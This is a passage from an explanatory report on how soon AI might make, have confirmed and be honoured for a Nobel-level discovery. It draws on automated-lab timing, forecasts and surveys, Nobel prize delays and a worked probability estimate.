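Automation can shorten the handling and waiting in an experiment, but it "cannot rush nature's clock", as Google DeepMind puts it. Suppose one round of an experiment on cells needs 48 hours of growth, 6 hours of handling and measurement, and 18 hours of waiting for people. A robot that eliminates the waiting and halves the handling and measurement time cuts the round from 72 hours to 51, which is 1.4 times as fast. If a chemist's reaction takes one hour, with the same 6 hours of handling and 17 hours of waiting, the robot cuts the round from 24 hours to 4, which is six times as fast. Self-driving laboratories should therefore help chemistry and materials science more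 than biology.

Automated laboratories are also expensive and suit only some kinds of experiment. Robots need someone to turn a procedure into exact steps, and much laboratory skill is hard to write down. King thinks people still have a better tacit understanding of experiments than machines do. Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for shared facilities. It stands to gain from this because it is investing in automated laboratories itself, but its reasoning is sound, since test facilities become more valuable when ideas are easier to produce. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of shared facilities.

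Speed is also not enough if the software misreads the measurements, as outside chemists concluded it had at the A-Lab.

### Discoveries that need few new experiments

The best counterargument is that some important findings don't need slow experiments. Sometimes the data already exist, as they did when Claude found repeats in published phage DNA in less than a day.

Ecology provides another example. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing whether chance alone could explain the changing mix of tree species in a forest, an idea known as neutral theory, but the calculation was too heavy to do on a large scale. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, built tools for exact calculations in physics with Claude and then had it look for uses in other fields. They applied the tools to an existing tree census from Barro Colorado Island in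 Panama, so no new fieldwork was needed. The mix of species appeared to be changing 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows, according to *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026).

The result is modest because ecologists already had other ways to test the theory. At first, many of the connections Claude found were correct but unremarkable, and Schwartz needed specialists to steer the work towards questions their fields cared about.

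AI agents can also struggle to retrieve the right data. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues gave agents 120 realistic requests for sets of virus sequences from a public database. The systems' average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. For one request about Ebola, the correct answer was 266 sequences, but Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106, then 15, then 5. A family tree built from one of its incomplete sets dated the origin of the 2014 outbreak to 1922. But the problem was easy to reduce. When the team gave the agents a program that retrieves the data in a fixed, reliable way, all of them scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%.

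In other cases the data don't exist, but the experiment is easy to run. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported signs that a ceramic could conduct electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any known material. Other laboratories could make the ceramic from ordinary ingredients, and a group in Tokyo had confirmed the result by the end of the year. Bednorz and Müller won the physics prize in 1987. If an AI system proposed a material like that, laboratories could confirm a Nobel-level result within months.

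But old data can suggest a discovery without confirming it. In 2007 astronomers found a very short, powerful burst of radio waves in a recording from 2001. Many suspected interference from a source on Earth until another team reported four more bursts in 2013. An AI system might have found the first burst the day after the telescope recorded it, but astronomers would still have wanted to see more bursts.

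### How soon could each field confirm a result?

These are rough estimates of how long other experts would take to confirm an important new result, starting from the day someone proposes it.

| Kind of result | What would confirm it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A proof checker, then experts reading the statement | Hours to weeks |
| A pattern in existing data | A second analysis, and preferably fresh data | Days to a year or more |
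| A material or reaction that is easy to make | Other laboratories making and measuring it | Weeks to months |
| A mechanism in cells | Repeat experiments, then tests in animals | Months to three years |
| A treatment for a slow disease | Large clinical trials | Five to ten years or more |
| A theory that needs a new instrument | Building it and collecting data | Ten years or more |

AI has done best in the first row, but a theorem rarely counts as a Nobel-level result. Materials and chemistry best combine speed with eligibility. This supports Rodriques, who named materials science as a likely field for his 2030 prediction. He also named treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which are much less likely to meet that date. A drug that an AI system proposed in 2027 would probably still be in trials at the end of 2030, although experts might already be convinced by then that the system had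 found the cause of the disease.

The time from a proposal to its confirmation by an independent laboratory would be a better measure of whether the bottleneck is easing than the number of hypotheses or papers, which can rise while the queue for testing gets longer. If materials scientists typically take a year to go from proposal to confirmation, and a self-driving laboratory repeatedly does it in a month with results that outside chemists accept, then automation is easing the bottleneck.

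In medicine, the most useful figure would be the share of AI-chosen drugs that succeed in mid-stage and late-stage trials, compared with other drugs for the same diseases. A clear improvement across dozens of drugs would show that AI is reducing the number of failed experiments, which could matter more than making each one faster. The social scientists in Anthropic's trial could provide evidence sooner. If their 14% lead in new projects becomes a similar lead in finished papers after another year or two, the delay was mostly the normal time it takes to write a paper. Otherwise, something other than data analysis is holding them back.

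## What forecasters expect and when a prize could follow

In August 2026, 91% of the Anthropic staff who answered a survey expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Two months earlier, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for an AI system's first Nobel Prize was 2039. Both groups could be right, because a system may be able to make a discovery years before it makes one, and the prize usually comes decades later.

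### Anthropic's surveys of the public and its staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. Of the US adults, 39% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online between 11 and 23 August, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees, from every department, between 9 and 12 August.

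A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), explains that people were asked when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled expert. They were to consider only what was technically possible, whether or not anyone would use AI for it. So someone could answer "by 2030" for the Nobel-level discovery and still think that none would happen by then, perhaps because the experiments would take too long. Matching a skilled expert is also an odd standard for this task, since most skilled experts never make a Nobel-level discovery.

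The 39% is the share of adults who said AI would have this ability by 2030, not the probability that it will. If every adult thought the chance was 60%, and answered yes to anything they thought likely, the share would be 100%. Likewise, the staff result does not mean that Anthropic's employees see a 91% chance.

Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 39% comes from roughly 5,500 people. The 39% also excludes people who chose "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% depending on the question. Counting them would lower the figure to 31% to 34%. Staff could not choose "don't know", but they could skip a question.

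Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, and the figure rose to 44%, the largest change on any question. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof nine days before this survey began. The announcement may have changed some people's minds, but the survey cannot show why the answers changed.

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mostly on how fast it will improve. Staff may expect faster progress partly because of their own experience with AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. But much of the work at an AI company is programming, which AI does unusually well, so this experience may be a poor guide to how much AI would help in a biology laboratory. People who expect AI to become very powerful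 are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the company benefits if customers and investors share their view.

### Two prediction websites

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the chance. The market *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* stood at 86% in September 2025. Its creator asked for "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field", rather than an obscure theorem or a technical task.

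Traders disagreed about whether AlphaFold had already met that description. One pointed out that it had won a $3 million Breakthrough Prize and took this as a sign of Nobel-level work. Another thought the market should perhaps have closed with a yes already, and a third asked whether the discovery had to be bigger than protein folding. A fourth proposed that AlphaFold should settle the question if it won a Nobel Prize. Its makers won one in October 2024, but the market was still open 11 months later.

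The 86% therefore combines the chance of a new discovery with the chance that the creator will eventually count an old one. If traders gave AlphaFold a 70% chance of counting, they would need to give a new discovery only a 53% chance to reach the same price, because 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.53 ≈ 0.86.

Metaculus collects forecasts without any betting. By June 2026, 70 people had answered its question *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022). They gave a 25% chance that an AI would win one by November 2029, 50% by June 2039 and 75% by 2081, with a 13.6% chance that it would not happen before 2200.

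The early part of that forecast is hard to defend. AI systems are not eligible for the prize, so one could win by November 2029 only if the rules changed and a committee chose it in 2027, 2028 or 2029. Forecasters may have had in mind a prize for people who use AI, but the question stayed open after AlphaFold's makers won one. The forecast also looks out of date, since the Metaculus question had 69 forecasters and the same median in July 2025.

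Neither website gives people much reason to forecast distant events carefully. A trader who thinks the 86% is too high has to tie up play money until 2030 to profit from betting against it. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, considers such markets a useful supplement to expert judgement but less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*.

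### Able to make, has made, made alone, won a prize

Wording affects every survey's results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 37% of people chose a middle answer between "more concerned" and "more excited", which some other surveys do not offer. All five surveys still found more Americans negative than positive, because each measured roughly the same attitude.

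Forecasts of a Nobel-level result differ more deeply because they are about different events. AlphaFold, for example, would settle some of the forecasting questions but not others.

| What has to happen | Forecast | Does AlphaFold settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 44% of US adults (September 2026) and 91% of Anthropic staff (August 2026) say yes | Arguably |
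| AI has made one by 2030 | 86% on Manifold (September 2025) | Traders disagreed |
| AI makes one alone | 10 to 50 years, according to King (October 2025) | No, because people chose the problem and redesigned the system |
| AI wins the prize itself | Median of June 2039 on Metaculus (June 2026) | No |
| People win a prize for an AI system they built | Already happened | Yes, in 2024 |

Metaculus also ran a question on the event in the last row, *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize*. Because it asked about the creators, it resolved as yes with the prize of October 2024, almost 15 years before 2039, the median forecast date for an AI system itself.

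News reports can obscure these distinctions. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) was about autonomous discovery. "Soon" fits Rodriques's date of 2030, but not King's range of 10 to 50 years.

None of these questions covers AI-assisted discovery, which is the easiest event to predict. Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expect about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. If scientists publish three Nobel-level results that year, and each is as likely to involve AI as any other paper, the chance that at least one involves AI would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, in that year alone.

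### What the expert panel got wrong about mathematics

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel of that name, LEAP for short. Its 339 members include highly cited AI researchers, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute looked for prominent experts of the kind policymakers consult. It also puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

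For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the experts answered questions about science between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Two of the questions are relevant to the prospect of a Nobel-level result, though none was about one directly. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
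| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, within a year of the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. One surprise would not show that the panel was badly wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, but other forecasters erred in the same direction. In June 2026, traders on a Manifold market set up by Max Weinzierl gave a 27% chance that anyone would solve Navier–Stokes by 2030. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

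Some of the panel's error came from the question's wording. It asked when a problem would be solved, but many of the experts with low forecasts predicted when the prize would be awarded. They thought 2027 was almost impossible because the Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it pays a prize. Experts also read "substantially assist" differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count any help that really sped up the work, while those with low forecasts wanted a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI. OpenAI's proof would probably meet even the stricter reading, since its agents found a way to keep the force smooth that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not found.

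In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do so within "a year or year and a half". Experts with high forecasts often treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company solved the problem about two months after Hassabis's deadline. Despite his commercial interest, his prediction was much closer than the typical independent expert's, though OpenAI's false claim about the Erdős problems later in 2025 shows why people are wary of such statements.

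Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, assumed that computing power would keep growing and extended trends from tests on which AI was already improving to 2030. It expected AI to be able to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs by then. By September 2026, AI was writing entire formal proofs, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem.

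Epoch had offered its forecast as a minimum, so it was not wrong, but the method cannot predict an ability until AI shows some sign of it. The researchers gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which larger models had not yet improved much. An AI system that chooses good research questions might arrive in the same way, with little warning from past trends, or it might not arrive by 2030. The method does not help predict which.

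Epoch's forecast for experimental science has held up so far. Epoch expected research done at a desk to flourish while physical work lagged behind. It thought AI's contributions were unlikely to lead to approved drugs by 2030, because any drug approved by then would already have to be in development. Some of LEAP's experts gave a similar reason for low forecasts of drug sales, noting that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started a phase 3 trial. Rentosertib has since started one, but it may not count towards the LEAP forecast, which covers only drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022.

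Forecasts about mathematics were too low, but that does not justify raising every forecast. AI exceeded expectations on work that a proof checker can verify, and this does not change how long a clinical trial takes.

Averages from panels like this also hide wide disagreement. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Profession explains little of this disagreement, since computer scientists, economists and people in industry gave similar forecasts as groups. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts.

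The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what the panel's members would say in 2030 about the speed of AI progress, but first reported the answers as the chances of slow, moderate or rapid progress. These can differ widely, because someone who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid may think there is almost no chance that it will be. The institute corrected its report after a reader called titotal explained the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

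### Why the prize usually takes decades

Scientists receive the prize an average of 17 years after the work that won it, according to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, which covers the whole history of the awards. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* puts the average at 20 years because it counts from the earliest research the prize recognised. The shortest wait in each science was one year, and the longest was 61 years, in physics.

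The wait has grown. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, compared early prizes with later ones:

| Share of prizes | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years of the discovery, before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Within 10 years of the discovery, after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| More than 20 years after the discovery, before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
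| More than 20 years after the discovery, after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

Exponential growth best fitted the data on the wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize. The wait grew by 1.2% a year in physics, which doubles it about every 58 years, and by 0.8% in chemistry and medicine, which doubles it about every 87. If this continued, by the end of this century the average physics or chemistry laureate would be older at the time of the award than the average person lives to be. Only living people can receive the prize, so the growth will have to slow before then.

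Nobody is sure why the wait has grown. Becattini and colleagues suspect that major discoveries have become rarer, so committees look further back to find them. Yian Yin of Cornell University suggests in Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* that there may instead now be more breakthroughs than prizes, which would create a queue. Yin adds that the importance of some work becomes clear only decades later.

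These explanations lead to different predictions for AI. If good candidates are scarce, a major discovery made with AI could win quickly. If there is a queue, AI will make it longer. Amodei's forecast implies about ten Nobel-level results a year in biology, while the medicine prize can honour at most two works a year. If the chemistry prize honoured two more, the queue would still grow by six a year.

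The wait for a prize also depends on the kind of discovery. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) compares things that scientists predicted and then observed with things they found unexpectedly and explained later. Counting from when a discovery was complete, the committees took more than twice as long to honour the unexpected ones. The Higgs particle was predicted, and the prize came a year after physicists found it, though Becattini and colleagues would count from the theory in the 1960s. A drug target that an AI system proposes and a laboratory then confirms would be a predicted discovery. The repeats that Claude noticed in phage DNA were unexpected, so on this measure the wait will not start until somebody explains what they do.

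AlphaFold was recognized unusually quickly. AlphaFold2 won the CASP protein-structure prediction competition in 2020, and its developers won a Nobel Prize four years later, half the time it took for CRISPR gene editing. Scientists already agreed that the problem mattered and that the test was fair, and many soon used the predictions in their own work. An AI-led discovery with the same advantages could win as quickly, but one that opens up a new question would not have those advantages.

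Other prizes can suggest that a Nobel may follow. AlphaFold's makers won a Lasker Award, a major American prize for medical research, in September 2023, 13 months before the Nobel. A trader on the Manifold market *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* linked to a report that 32 Lasker winners had gone on to receive a Nobel in the previous 20 years.

### A worked estimate

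Four things have to happen for AI to lead a Nobel-level discovery by the end of 2030 and for the work to win a prize by 2040. The chance of all four is the product of the chances of each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, which readers can replace with their own.

- **Made: 60%.** By the end of 2030, scientists working with AI produce a finding in physics, chemistry or medicine that would be at Nobel level if it held up.
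- **Confirmed: 50%.** Other laboratories show by 2035 that it is right.
- **Credited: 50%.** Experts agree that an AI system supplied the decisive idea, which makes it an AI-led discovery.
- **Honoured: 7%.** A committee gives the people involved a prize by 2040.

In figures from Becattini and colleagues, an average of 14% of prizes across the three sciences since 1985 came within ten years of the discovery. The 7% estimate is half of that, based on a guess that half of confirmed Nobel-level findings ever win, since there are few prizes and many deserving people.

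Multiplying the steps in order gives 60%, then 30%, then 15%, then about 1%. So a person with these beliefs could consistently say that AI will probably have produced a candidate by 2030, that a confirmed AI-led discovery is unlikely, and that a prize for it by 2040 is very unlikely. Extending the deadline to 2050 raises the last input to 23%, because about 46% of recent prizes came within 20 years, and the final probability to about 3.5%.

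The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Chance of a prize by 2040 | High value | Chance of a prize by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made (60%) | 20% | 0.4% | 90% | 1.6% |
| Confirmed (50%) | 20% | 0.4% | 80% | 1.7% |
| Credited (50%) | 10% | 0.2% | 90% | 1.9% |
| Honoured (7%) | 2% | 0.3% | 50% | 7.5% |

Raising "made" from 60% to 90%, a much more optimistic view of AI itself, adds about half a percentage point to the estimate. Assuming that committees move as fast as they did for AlphaFold adds more than six points. The estimate is 32% with all four inputs at their high values and less than 0.01% with all four at their low values. Clark and Wolf disagree mostly about the inputs "made" and "credited", so whether a prize is awarded by 2040 would be a poor way to settle their disagreement.

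The estimate is too low for two reasons. First, findings that are easy to confirm also tend to win prizes sooner. Suppose half of the possible findings are new materials, with an 80% chance of confirmation and then a 13% chance of a prize by 2040, and half are theories, with chances of 20% and 1%. The averages are still 50% and 7%, which multiply to 3.5%, but the correct figure is the average of 0.8 × 0.13 and 0.2 × 0.01, which is 5.3%. Using it would raise the final answer from about 1% to 1.6%.

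The other weakness is that the calculation covers only one finding. Each finding has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.07, or 1.75%, chance of getting through the remaining three steps. If AI produced five such findings by 2030, the chance that at least one would get through is about 8%, and with 40 findings it is about 50%. These figures assume the findings are independent, which becomes unrealistic as they compete for the same few prizes. Still, the number of findings matters more than whether there is one at all, and none of the surveys, markets or panels has included a question about it.
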